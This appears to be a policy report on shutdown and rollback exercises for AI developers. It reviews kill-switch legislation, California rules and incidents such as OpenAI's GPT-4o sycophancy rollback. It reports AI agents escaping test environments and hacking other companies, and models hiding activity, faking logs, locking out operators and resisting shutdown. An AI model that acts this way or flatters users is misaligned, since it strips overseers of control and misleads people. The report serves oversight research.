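# Regulator-designed adverse scenario exercises for testing AI developers' shutdown and rollback

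## What a test of shutdown and rollback has to show

Shutdown and rollback are the two main ways an AI developer can take a dangerous or faulty model out of use. A shutdown stops the model altogether, while a rollback replaces it with an earlier version so that the developer can keep serving customers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require developers of advanced AI to stay able to throttle, suspend or shut down their products (Hall, *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Scientific American, September 2026).

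An AI developer may be able to shut down or roll back a model without having shown that it can. Regulators in other industries require firms to demonstrate their abilities in adverse scenarios, which are hypothetical bad events written in advance. Bank supervisors use them to test whether a bank would survive a deep recession, and nuclear regulators use them to watch a plant's staff handle a simulated accident. What a similar exercise would have to show at an AI company depends first on what there is to switch off.

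### How a model reaches its users

A frontier developer is a company that trains and runs the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that set how strongly the nodes of a neural network act on one another. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, which is called inference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a person asking a chatbot to plan a trip.

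Customers of most frontier models have no access to the weights. They send requests through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and receive the output. Other components, such as content filters and web access, sit between the customer and the model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface and other components. Other businesses can build their own products, such as customer service chatbots, on top of a developer's model. The developer's own staff also use models, sometimes ones that are unavailable to the public.

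A developer's models run on specialised chips in data centres, which the developer may own or rent from a cloud company. Some cloud companies also sell their own customers access to the model. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run one are more numerous, smaller and harder to detect than those that could train it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper on cutting the electricity to a runaway system, describes this as one of the main obstacles to any forced stop.

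AI agents further complicate shutdown and rollback. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser, a memory and a computer interface, to pursue a goal with little human supervision. It can edit files, send messages and make payments. The effects of these actions are in other people's systems, which the developer does not control.

### Throttling, suspending, shutting down, rolling back

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early study of incident response for frontier AI, describes a range of restrictions that a developer can place on a model already in use. The mildest is throttling, in which the developer caps requests per hour or the number of users or applications. The developer can also remove single abilities, such as web browsing. Suspension stops the model temporarily for some or all customers but keeps it ready to resume. Shutdown means stopping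 all inference of a model that the developer controls, directly or through its cloud partners, including use by its own staff. In the paper, shutdown covers several measures, from withdrawing the model from the market to cutting power to the machines or permanently destroying the model.

Rollback replaces a deployed model or its settings with an earlier version while service continues. A shutdown should end all output, but after a rollback the system should still produce plenty of output, all of it from the right version. An examiner therefore has to confirm that the earlier version is running as well as that the new one has stopped.

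Stops also differ in scope. The software company MuleSoft sells a product that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable, but he called a global one almost impossible.

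### Each switch has its own owner

Whether a stop is local or global depends partly on who can carry it out. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji et al., 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts possible stops into intervention levels, from the hardware and buildings a system needs to the software and communications through which it acts. Each level has one or more intervention owners, who have the technical control to carry out an order to stop. An owner need not be the developer.

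Owners at every level can also choose between narrow and broad actions. They can block one network address or cut the links between many, and disconnect one chip in a data centre or the entire site. Broader actions interrupt more unrelated work. Disconnecting a site, for example, would also cut off a hospital whose software runs there. CSET would therefore have officials ask where the incident comes from, which action would stop it with the least disruption, who can take that action and how to reach them, and how to verify the result.

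Colgan and colleagues similarly describe a series of escalating responses to an AI system that has escaped control. The reasons they give for why those responses could fail are a useful list of things an exercise might test.

| Response | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and monitoring | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Voluntary network cut, withdrawal of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has accounts that no person knows about |
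| Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| Shutdown of the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or has itself lost control |
| Forced network cut | Network carriers and exchanges, colocation operators | One missed path is enough to keep the system connected, and the legal powers are untested |
| Cut from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site going, or the agent finds computers abroad |

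Only the third response belongs to the developer alone. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a developer licenses its weights to a mid-sized firm, which adapts the model and runs it on leased machines. The licence governs what the firm may build but gives the developer no operational control. The developer could stop every copy on its own servers within minutes, while an inspector watched, and the adapted agent would keep running. An exercise at a developer therefore needs a list of the places where the model runs before timing begins.

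When a developer releases a model's weights for download, each download is a full copy on someone else's computer. The developer has no technical means of stopping that copy or making its owner delete it, and users can more easily remove its safeguards. Stolen or leaked weights pose the same problem. O'Brien and colleagues therefore limit their framework to models that people reach through an interface the developer controls, and a shutdown exercise has the same limit.

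### Five steps, and what can go wrong at each

If the model runs where the developer can reach it, a response has five steps: detecting the problem, deciding to act, executing the decision, verifying that it worked, and restoring a safe service. O'Brien and colleagues divide the process into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes four phases in China's emergency law. The five-step division is more useful for testing because each step can fail while the others work.

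Detection is far from reliable. Axios reported in September 2026 that Anthropic tested its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks in 10 trials. The monitoring missed the same half of the attacks in all 10 trials and caught only eight of the 40 every time. The attacks were deliberately hard to detect, so these figures do not give a detection rate for ordinary incidents. But a drill that opens with an official announcing "your model is misbehaving" skips detection, a step at which a real response may well fail. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* adds that outside evaluators do little to validate developers' own detection methods.

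The decision to shut down a model can stall even when the alarm works. The same RAND work found no clear thresholds in the industry's safety frameworks for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. Vermeer also doubts that companies have the incentive to use a kill switch, even where it is trivial to build one, because they would lose customers and a lead over competitors. O'Brien and colleagues use an imaginary incident to show what a decision made in advance would look like. At one in the morning, a model starts giving answers unrelated to users' requests. By five the security team has worked out that something is hijacking requests, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team leader consults the playbook and shuts the model down without asking anyone. An examiner can find out whether a real team leader has that authority and would dare to use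 it.

Carrying out a shutdown or rollback raises the ownership problems described above, as well as simpler ones. The command may not have been tried since the last software change, or nobody may answer the cloud partner's emergency number. Customers' applications may also break as soon as the model stops, which O'Brien and colleagues warn could lead to deaths in some industries.

It is easy to forget to verify that a shutdown worked. In the imaginary incident, an automatic limit closed the interface to most users early on, but a short list of essential customers kept their access, and about 15% of their requests still got unrelated answers. The stop would have looked complete on a dashboard that counted only public traffic. Colgan and colleagues go further and imagine an agent that feeds its operator false logs. An outside examiner would therefore want evidence from more than one source,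 such as test requests from the examiner's own accounts and the cloud partner's record of which machines were busy.

The last step is restoring service, and the main danger is doing it too soon. O'Brien and colleagues ask for extensive testing before a withdrawn model returns, ideally with outside auditors, and a very high bar for any model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe. They also warn that promising minimum uptime, as ordinary contracts do, puts pressure on the developer to bring a dangerous model back early. While the model is withdrawn, customers with safety-critical uses need a fallback, such as an older model, conventional software or a human operator.

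### Why rollback is more than loading old weights

Going back to an older model, the fallback most people think of first, may take more than swapping one file for another. According to *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a full recovery may also need the earlier configuration, the matching versions of tools and APIs, the routing that directs requests, and information on whether the old version can work with the agent's stored memory. A developer that keeps the weights but loses track of the rest may not be able to restore a working system.

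The old version also needs computers to run on. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, which it described as a small and low-cost step. But it retires old models from public use because the cost and complexity of keeping them available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models on offer. It retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Before a stored model can answer anyone, staff have to find chips for it and load it. In an emergency, the obvious chips to use are those running the faulty model. A trial that moves one per cent of traffic to the old version would not reveal a shortage of chips.

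Rolling back to an older model can also break the products of customers who have rebuilt them around an ability of the new one. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to agree on fallbacks with such customers in advance and write them into contracts.

Rolling back to an earlier model also restores that model's flaws. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that prompt injection attacks, which hide instructions in material the model reads, succeeded less often as training improved. An earlier model will therefore tend to be easier to attack than the one it replaces. It may also share the fault that prompted the rollback. O'Brien and colleagues allow for withdrawing several past versions at once when nobody knows whether rolling back would help.

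The hardest limit on rollback is that an operator may be unable to undo what an agent has already done. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own context, which the operator can always cut back to an earlier point, from the agent's changes to the outside world, which the operator can reverse only in part. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) give three conditions for exact restoration. First, there must be a full record of the earlier state. Second, whoever restores that state must already have the power to write it back without anyone else's help. Third, no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change in the meantime, which rules out exact restoration once an email has reached a customer.

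Waghmare and Sufi also found that a technically perfect restoration can do damage. In trials with text files, restoring a saved copy returned the file to its starting state but erased whatever a colleague had added since. A more careful merge kept the colleague's work where the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits to be resolved later. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created could also erase a row added by a later user, and leave no sign that anything had happened. Waghmare and Sufi also rated the reversibility of 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 tools outside the most harmless class, they put 115 in the least reversible one. These ratings are drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 with AI assistance, he agreed with the draft in only 75 cases, though most of his changes were towards less reversible.

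When an action can't be undone, engineers use compensation, a second action that makes up for the first, as a refund does for a payment. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends that designers define a compensating action for each action with outside effects. It acknowledges that some actions have none and that compensation is harder when several agents work at once. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered on agents with lasting memory offer any rollback mechanism.

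A rollback exercise must therefore record how long it takes before customers are getting answers from the earlier version. It must also record what the withdrawn version's agents did outside the developer's systems, separating actions the developer has reversed, actions it has compensated for and actions that will not be undone. The time is easy to measure and will be minutes or hours, but the record of the agents' actions depends on logs that the developer must have kept before the exercise began.

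### From declaring an ability to exercising it

A declared capability is one that a firm states or documents but has not performed before an outside observer. An exercised capability is one that the firm has performed under observation, with the result measured. Developers' answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, show how much can depend on declared capabilities. The institute asked whether each company had, within the past 12 months, successfully tested rolling back a whole model worldwide within 12 hours, and whether it had held a full live emergency drill.

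In the answers that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published, Zhipu AI and xAI both ticked the box for a tested rollback but not the one for a live drill. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Zhipu, by then renamed Z.ai, ticked every item, including the drill. OpenAI chose "other" both times, wrote that it can roll models back globally, and cited its withdrawal of an overly flattering update to GPT-4o. Anthropic's 2026 answer was a set of links to its policies. These answers may all be true, but a tick gives no measured time or witness's name, so nobody outside Z.ai can say what its drill consisted of.

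Written policies have the same weakness, and some only promise procedures that the company has yet to develop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's incident procedures a score of 50%, partly because the company had written that it "will develop" them. Anthropic had promised exercises in the same passage. A withdrawal after a real incident is better evidence than a plan, and *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a classification of responses to AI incidents, separates the two for that reason. But a real incident tests only the response to the failure that occurred, often with no independent observer present.

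Exercises vary in how convincingly they show that a developer can carry out a shutdown or rollback. The weakest is a written attestation, in which an executive signs a statement that the developer has this ability. The attestation shows that someone has taken responsibility, and it may expose the firm to penalties if it is false, but it gives no evidence that the procedure works.

In a tabletop exercise, staff sit together and say what they would do as the organisers give them injects, which are pieces of news or data that move the scenario on. This is a cheap way to discover that two departments each thought the other would call the cloud partner, or that nobody on the night shift is authorised to give the order. Because nothing is switched off, the exercise cannot uncover a command that fails. Staff would rehearse incident response playbooks, and the AI and security specialists consulted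 for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked developing these third among the most cost-effective projects in the field.

A functional drill tests one function by actually carrying it out. Engineers might load last month's model and send it live requests, or withdraw all credentials from one group of agents. The observer learns whether the function works, how long it takes and at what scale. The drill does not test whether the alarm would have reached those engineers.

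A full-scale exercise runs the whole response with real staff and systems, from the first sign of trouble to a verified stop or a working older version. It is the only type of exercise that lets an observer time the entire response. It interrupts service for paying customers unless the developer confines it to a share of its traffic, in which case the result applies only to that share. If the developer knows the date in advance, it can put its best people on shift and keep spare chips free.

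An unannounced exercise shows how ready the firm is on an ordinary day, because staff cannot prepare for it. It need not be full-scale. A caller could telephone the duty officer at three in the morning and ask them to start the procedure but stop just before the last command. This would not interrupt service or test whether the firm can detect a problem, but it would show whether the officer answers and knows what to do. Even a full-scale surprise exercise with a cooperative model is poor evidence that the firm could stop a model that works against its operators, unless people or software play the part of such a model.

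### The parts of a test

Any adverse scenario test has four parts: a scenario, a measurement, a pass mark and a consequence. In a shutdown exercise, the scenario might be that agents running on the newest model have begun to copy customers' passwords. The measurement could be the number of minutes from the first inject to the last output received by the regulator's own test accounts. The pass mark, without which the exercise is only a rehearsal, is the longest time the regulator will accept. It needs a justification, such as the harm the agents could do in each further hour. The consequence of failing might be a repeat within a month, publication of the result or a limit on releasing new models. Without a consequence, the firm can fail every year with little penalty.

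Tests with these four parts come in two forms. In the first, someone calculates the outcome. A bank stress test, for example, estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a hypothetical recession, and no borrower defaults. Such a test can cover disasters that nobody would stage, but it is exposed to model risk, the danger that a wrong or outdated calculation will lead to wrong decisions. In the second, the firm acts and an observer records what happens, such as when the last server shut down. This removes most of the calculation, but the firm can still optimize to the test, which means changing what the test measures without a matching change in the risk it stands for. A developer could do this by keeping one well-trained team and one reserved block of chips for the inspector's visit while the rest of its service ran with no spare capacity.

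## What AI laws and proposals make developers prove

Lawmakers can ask a developer for a signed statement, a published document, an outside inspection, or an observed shutdown. Only the observed shutdown makes the developer use the capability it claims to have. California's law on frontier AI, in force since the start of 2026, mainly requires documents. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut a model down, but officials would check this ability only after an emergency order. A California state report of November 2026 goes further than either and recommends that developers demonstrate the ability.

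### California's law asks for documents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, the law largely concerns public reporting of AI systems' capabilities, intended uses, risks and safety incidents. Developers with substantial revenue must also publish a safety framework every year. The framework must describe who governs safety at the company, how the company's practices align with recognised standards, and how it identifies, assesses and reduces major risks. A developer can satisfy a duty like this by describing a shutdown procedure, even if no one has ever used it.

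*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes a dilemma for policymakers. If they write detailed rules too early, they may entrench practices that don't work, but if they wait, they leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore trusts companies to design their own safeguards and publish the evidence, and gives government bodies some power to verify their claims. The law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The same dilemma applies to shutdown exercises, since nobody yet knows what a good one looks like at an AI company, and this is a reason to start with documents. But SB 53 is supposed to generate evidence, and timing one observed shutdown would provide better evidence than more written procedure.

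Even the duty to publish has led to a dispute. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including assessments of loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the Midas Project is right about the law, a company's own promises can become binding. A developer that promised a yearly shutdown drill would then have to hold one, but it would also have a good reason to drop the promise from next year's framework.

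### The AI Kill Switch Act asks for an ability

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. Lieu's office gave two recent events as reasons in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026): an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked into another company, and the Commerce Department had used export law to shut down two Anthropic models. The office also objected that nothing required developers to keep "a functioning ability to intervene".

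The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems developed using more than $100 million of computing power. It applies to a company that runs such a system, offers it to others through an interface or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update these definitions annually. As written, they exclude companies that train a very expensive model but use it only in-house, as well as start-ups in their first year of sales.

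DHS would have 90 days after enactment to write a rule requiring covered companies to be technically able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

DHS would have to consider a second list of measures but would not have to require them: throttling, disabling a single ability, suspending the system, and moving "an operation dependent on such technology" to a backup or an earlier version. Lieu's office overstated the bill by describing throttling as a requirement. Rollback is also optional, and the wording suggests a way to keep a hospital or a bank running while the main model is off, which is narrower than a developer replacing a faulty model for all its customers.

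The bill would require a company to "maintain" its shutdown capability but not to test it, even before releasing a model. It also sets no maximum time for a shutdown. DHS might argue that a company can't maintain the capability without testing it, and so require drills in its rule. A company could reply that Congress provided for verification elsewhere in the bill and limited it to emergencies. DHS would also have to publish standards for shutting systems down, due 90 days after the binding rule. These could describe a drill in detail, but they would be voluntary.

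### An audit that starts after the emergency

The bill provides for verification in its emergency powers. DHS could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

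A company that received an order would have to carry out several tasks "as soon as practicable":

- preserve the model weights and the system's operating data
- notify users and operators, as far as practicable, of the order and how it might affect them
- confirm to DHS that it had carried out the order.

The duty to preserve the weights rules out permanently destroying the model, the most drastic form of shutdown. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If DHS did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

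After the company's confirmation, DHS would have to verify compliance through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or other forensic review. These are good ways to check a shutdown because they do not rely on the company's word, but they come so late that DHS might first learn whether a company's switch worked while a dangerous system was running. The confirmation also triggers the duty to verify. A company that tried to stop its model and failed would have nothing to confirm, so the bill would not require DHS to investigate, though DHS could still do so under its general powers.

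The penalties would give companies a strong reason to build a switch. DHS could fine a company up to $2 million for each day of an ordinary violation and up to $20 million for each day it violated the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, 25 days of fines would equal a year's covered revenue for a company at the $500 million minimum for coverage. DHS would have to consider good-faith efforts and voluntary disclosure when setting a fine.

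The bill never mentions drills, but other provisions would affect them. A minor violation or technical defect would not count if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovery, so a company that ran its own drill, found a broken switch and quickly repaired it might owe nothing. This protects companies that look for faults, but a company that never ran a drill might never discover the defect, and would face a penalty only if DHS or an emergency exposed it.

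The definition of a covered incident also leaves out most of what happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". If a model resisted shutdown in a drill, the company would probably not have to report it within 15 days. Companies could therefore test more freely, but DHS could remain unaware of a very important finding. Even if a company gave DHS the results, the results would be exempt from freedom of information laws as long as they were nonpublic. A regulator would need clearer powers to publish which companies had failed.

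Supporters of the bill describe a stronger requirement than its text contains. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that advanced models should never go into use "without a reliable off switch". The bill would make it illegal for a covered company to lack a switch, but nobody outside the company would get evidence of how reliable the switch was before it was needed.

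One proposal for military AI puts more emphasis on rollback. *Silicon Valley can’t own the Pentagon’s kill switch*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that the government should have the contractual and technical authority to stop AI systems that missions depend on, freeze an approved version or return to a previous one, and keep essential operations going if it falls out with the supplier. A contract is a practical way to require rollback, because the buyer can refuse to pay until it has seen the earlier version working.

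### California moves from documents to demonstration

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* on September 18, 2026, after reports of AI agents defeating their developers' security and hacking other companies. The order gave the state's Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes to California's AI laws. As part of that work, the agency had to examine the idea of a mandatory "kill switch" for the most advanced models. An independent verification organization, an outside body that the state certifies to assess AI models and systems for safety risks, would keep checking that the switch worked.

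CBS News pointed out in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* that the order did not require any developer to have a switch. But the order's wording went beyond the federal bill. An inspector can't judge how well a switch works by reading about it, and a check made in January may be out of date by March if engineers have changed the software that carries out the command.

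The outside checkers do not exist yet. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that the law providing for them, SB 813, became final on September 9, 2026. A California State Assembly committee analysing an earlier version described them as "effectively super-auditors" that could judge whether a system went beyond minimum compliance. Newsom's order gave the state until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria and procedures for applying. A certified organisation is therefore unlikely to observe a shutdown before the middle of 2027, even if the legislature acts quickly.

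The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, summarizes the report as proposing that companies develop "verified risk-containment protocols to shut down their models if needed" and that the state gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story republished by the Lost Coast Outpost, lists a recommendation that developers of large AI systems "demonstrate the ability to shut down models in emergencies".

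The choice between these descriptions in a bill affects what a developer must prove. An auditor could verify a protocol by reading it, interviewing the staff it names and confirming that the telephone numbers work, but to demonstrate an ability, the company has to use it. Even then, a legislature would have to decide whether stopping a test copy is enough, how often the company must repeat the demonstration and what happens if it fails. Without those details, a developer could meet the requirement by switching off one server in front of an auditor.

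Who pays the auditor also matters. At a California Senate hearing in October 2026, Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that they would keep working with them. The state report recommends licensing auditors and revoking the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. It also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself instead of letting companies hire their own. State assignment would improve shutdown exercises, because an auditor that hopes to be hired again has a reason to accept a date that suits the company and little reason to call the night shift without warning.

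The recommendations are not law. California's legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7, 2026, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with them to enact "real shutdown authority". That phrase refers to the state's power to order a shutdown and does not commit him to making companies show in advance that they could comply.

| Instrument | Evidence from the developer | When an outsider would see a shutdown | Status in early December 2026 |
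|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Published frameworks and reports | No demonstration required | In force |
| SB 813 | Assessment by a certified outside body | Depends on what the body examines | Enacted; certification still to be set up |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A maintained ability, and confirmation after an order | During or after a real emergency | Bill |
| Order N-9-26 | None; it asked for recommendations | Repeatedly, under the option it raised | In force, but no duty on developers to have a switch |
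| *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | A demonstrated ability to shut down | Before an emergency, if a law follows the recommendation | Recommendation |

### Who may give the order?

Critics of kill-switch laws raise more basic questions than whether the switch works. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

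The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses this. The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and the bill lists actions the order could include. But the bill sets no minimum amount of damage for the loss-of-control scenario that triggers an order, so an agent that deleted some files its user wanted to keep could arguably qualify. DHS would have to act in proportion to the incident, but it would also judge what is proportionate, so Klaassen and Frazier's worry about justification still applies.

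Federal officials can already force a partial stop by other means. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) judged the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The case weakens the objection that a kill-switch law would create a wholly new government power. It also supports Lieu's argument for a dedicated procedure with defined triggers and a right of appeal.

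An exercise can show whether the people who hold the power can use it in time, though it cannot settle who should hold it. The officials who would issue the order have to take part, because a drill that begins when the order reaches the company leaves out the earlier consultation between three parts of the federal government.

### Can anyone carry it out?

Colgan and colleagues find that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could cut the electricity both quickly and lawfully. If companies did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. In two recent events, data centres kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection.

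These findings strengthen the case for testing the developer's own switch, because a failure at the first step does more harm if every later step is slow. They are sometimes also a reason for pessimism about kill switches in general.

The harder problem is that a law may apply to the wrong company. In Colgan and colleagues' example, a firm runs an agent adapted from a licensed model, and the agent breaks into several hundred organisations. The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not cover that firm, because it is unlikely to earn $500 million from the system. It would probably cover the developer, which cannot stop the adapted agent. DHS also could not use the bill's emergency power against the data centre unless the data centre's owner were a covered company. DHS might try to interpret the duty to maintain a shutdown capability as banning licences that give the developer no means of stopping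 the model, but the bill does not make that clear.

Colgan and colleagues also explain how the faster responses could fail, so that only cutting the power remains. The developer may be unwilling or unable to act, an AI system may have turned the company's own credentials and monitoring against it, or the people in charge may not agree soon enough that they have lost control. Authority to issue orders, which both the federal bill and the California report would create, addresses unwillingness. A demonstration like the one California is considering would reveal some kinds of inability. An ordinary demonstration would show little about how a company would respond if its monitoring had been turned against it, because the staff would be working with accurate monitoring. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could cause all of these failures at once by deceiving the people who would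 otherwise stop it.

### Would a switch do more harm than good?

Other opponents reject the switch altogether. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) begins with an AI system that changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out its operators, then attacks air traffic control and the electricity grid. The article treats such scenarios as science fiction. The lockout is one of the easier parts to test. An examiner could disable the operators' usual accounts before a drill and see whether they had another way in.

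A more serious danger is that a shutdown itself could cause harm, because hospitals, utilities and other services may depend on the model. The AI Kill Switch Act would require DHS to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing its rule. That risk is a reason to practise moving customers to a fallback before an emergency, and to plan the drills carefully, since a badly planned one could cause the same disruption.

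The UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported the refusal under a headline warning about systems "created in the US". The worry is that a country that restrains its own developers gains no control over foreign ones and may fall behind them.

Supporters of the American bill answer the point about competition by arguing that control helps a company grow. In the announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network likens such controls to a car's brakes, which make it safe to drive fast. He expects developers that can shut down their agents to win customers and enter higher-stakes markets, but he offers no evidence that customers choose suppliers this way. Even if he is right, his argument is of little help to a country exposed mainly to models that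 run abroad. British officials could ask a foreign developer to show that it can cut off service to the UK, but they would not learn from such a test whether the developer could stop the model elsewhere.

### Examiners inside the company

Several proposals would put outside examiners inside AI companies permanently. In his order, Newsom asked the state to study whether large developers should have independent verification organizations on site to carry out periodic audits and evaluations. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would instead use federal examiners with full access to facilities and models. They would review safeguards during model development, and their work would be limited to national security, excluding business decisions and content moderation.

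The proposal borrows from federal oversight of large financial institutions and nuclear power plants. It also cites the Defense Contract Management Agency, which stations staff in military suppliers' factories. Before such oversight began, government agencies would have six months to publish hazard levels for AI models, including levels for loss of control, and the safeguards for each level. The proposal does not include a programme of shutdown exercises, but one would fit naturally with the hazard levels. For instance, the agencies could require a tabletop exercise at a low level and an observed full-scale shutdown at the highest.

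Resident examiners would have advantages over visitors in such an exercise. They would know which cloud partners the company used last month and which engineer really understands the traffic controls. They could start a drill without alerting the company, since they would already have passes and accounts. They could also notice if the company had kept spare chips free for the day of a test.

The arrangement has its own risks. People who work beside a company's staff for years may come to see its problems as the staff do, and Saurous's remark suggests that even visiting auditors feel some of that pressure. Federal examiners would not depend on the company for their fees, which removes one source of pressure, but they would still depend on its engineers to explain how its systems work unless the government hired people who could find out for themselves.

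## What real AI shutdowns and rollbacks have shown

Three well-documented events show how AI developers have withdrawn models. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o. In June 2026 Anthropic cut off access to two new models on government orders. In July 2026 OpenAI shut down a research model after agents running on it broke into another company's systems. Accounts from the companies and notices from their partners and customers include enough dates and times to compare how long most of the steps took.

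### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o, April 2025

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began releasing an update to the model on April 24 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

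According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and the model did well in the company's other tests, including a trial with a small number of users. The company trusted those results and released the update.

OpenAI then monitored feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports from users that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas.

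OpenAI responded in two stages. Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. On Tuesday its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in a post that the rollback was complete for free users but not for paying ones (quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*).

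This was an easy rollback. The previous version had been in service until a few days earlier, so customers had little time to build products around the new one. Both versions were updates of the same model, so OpenAI probably didn't need to find different chips. Even so, the rollback took about twice as long as the 12 hours in the Future of Life Institute's survey question, which OpenAI answered by citing this case.

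OpenAI announced on May 2 that GPT-4o traffic was going to the previous version, but it published no measurements to confirm this, and outsiders could not easily check. A ChatGPT user can tell when a model has stopped answering, but has trouble telling which version is running, because two versions of the same model look alike on the screen and a change of tone is weak evidence.

### The block on Anthropic's models, June 2026

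The first known warning in this case came from outside the developer, when Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, reportedly raised concerns about Anthropic's new Fable 5 model with senior officials (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). On Friday, June 12, the White House called Anthropic, described Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a threat to national security and gave the company 90 minutes to disable them, according to the Miami Herald. The written order came hours later.

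Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic would have needed a licence before giving any foreign person access. The company could not realistically separate foreign users from the rest in time, so it disabled both models for every customer and left its other models running. This interrupted more work than a narrower stop would have.

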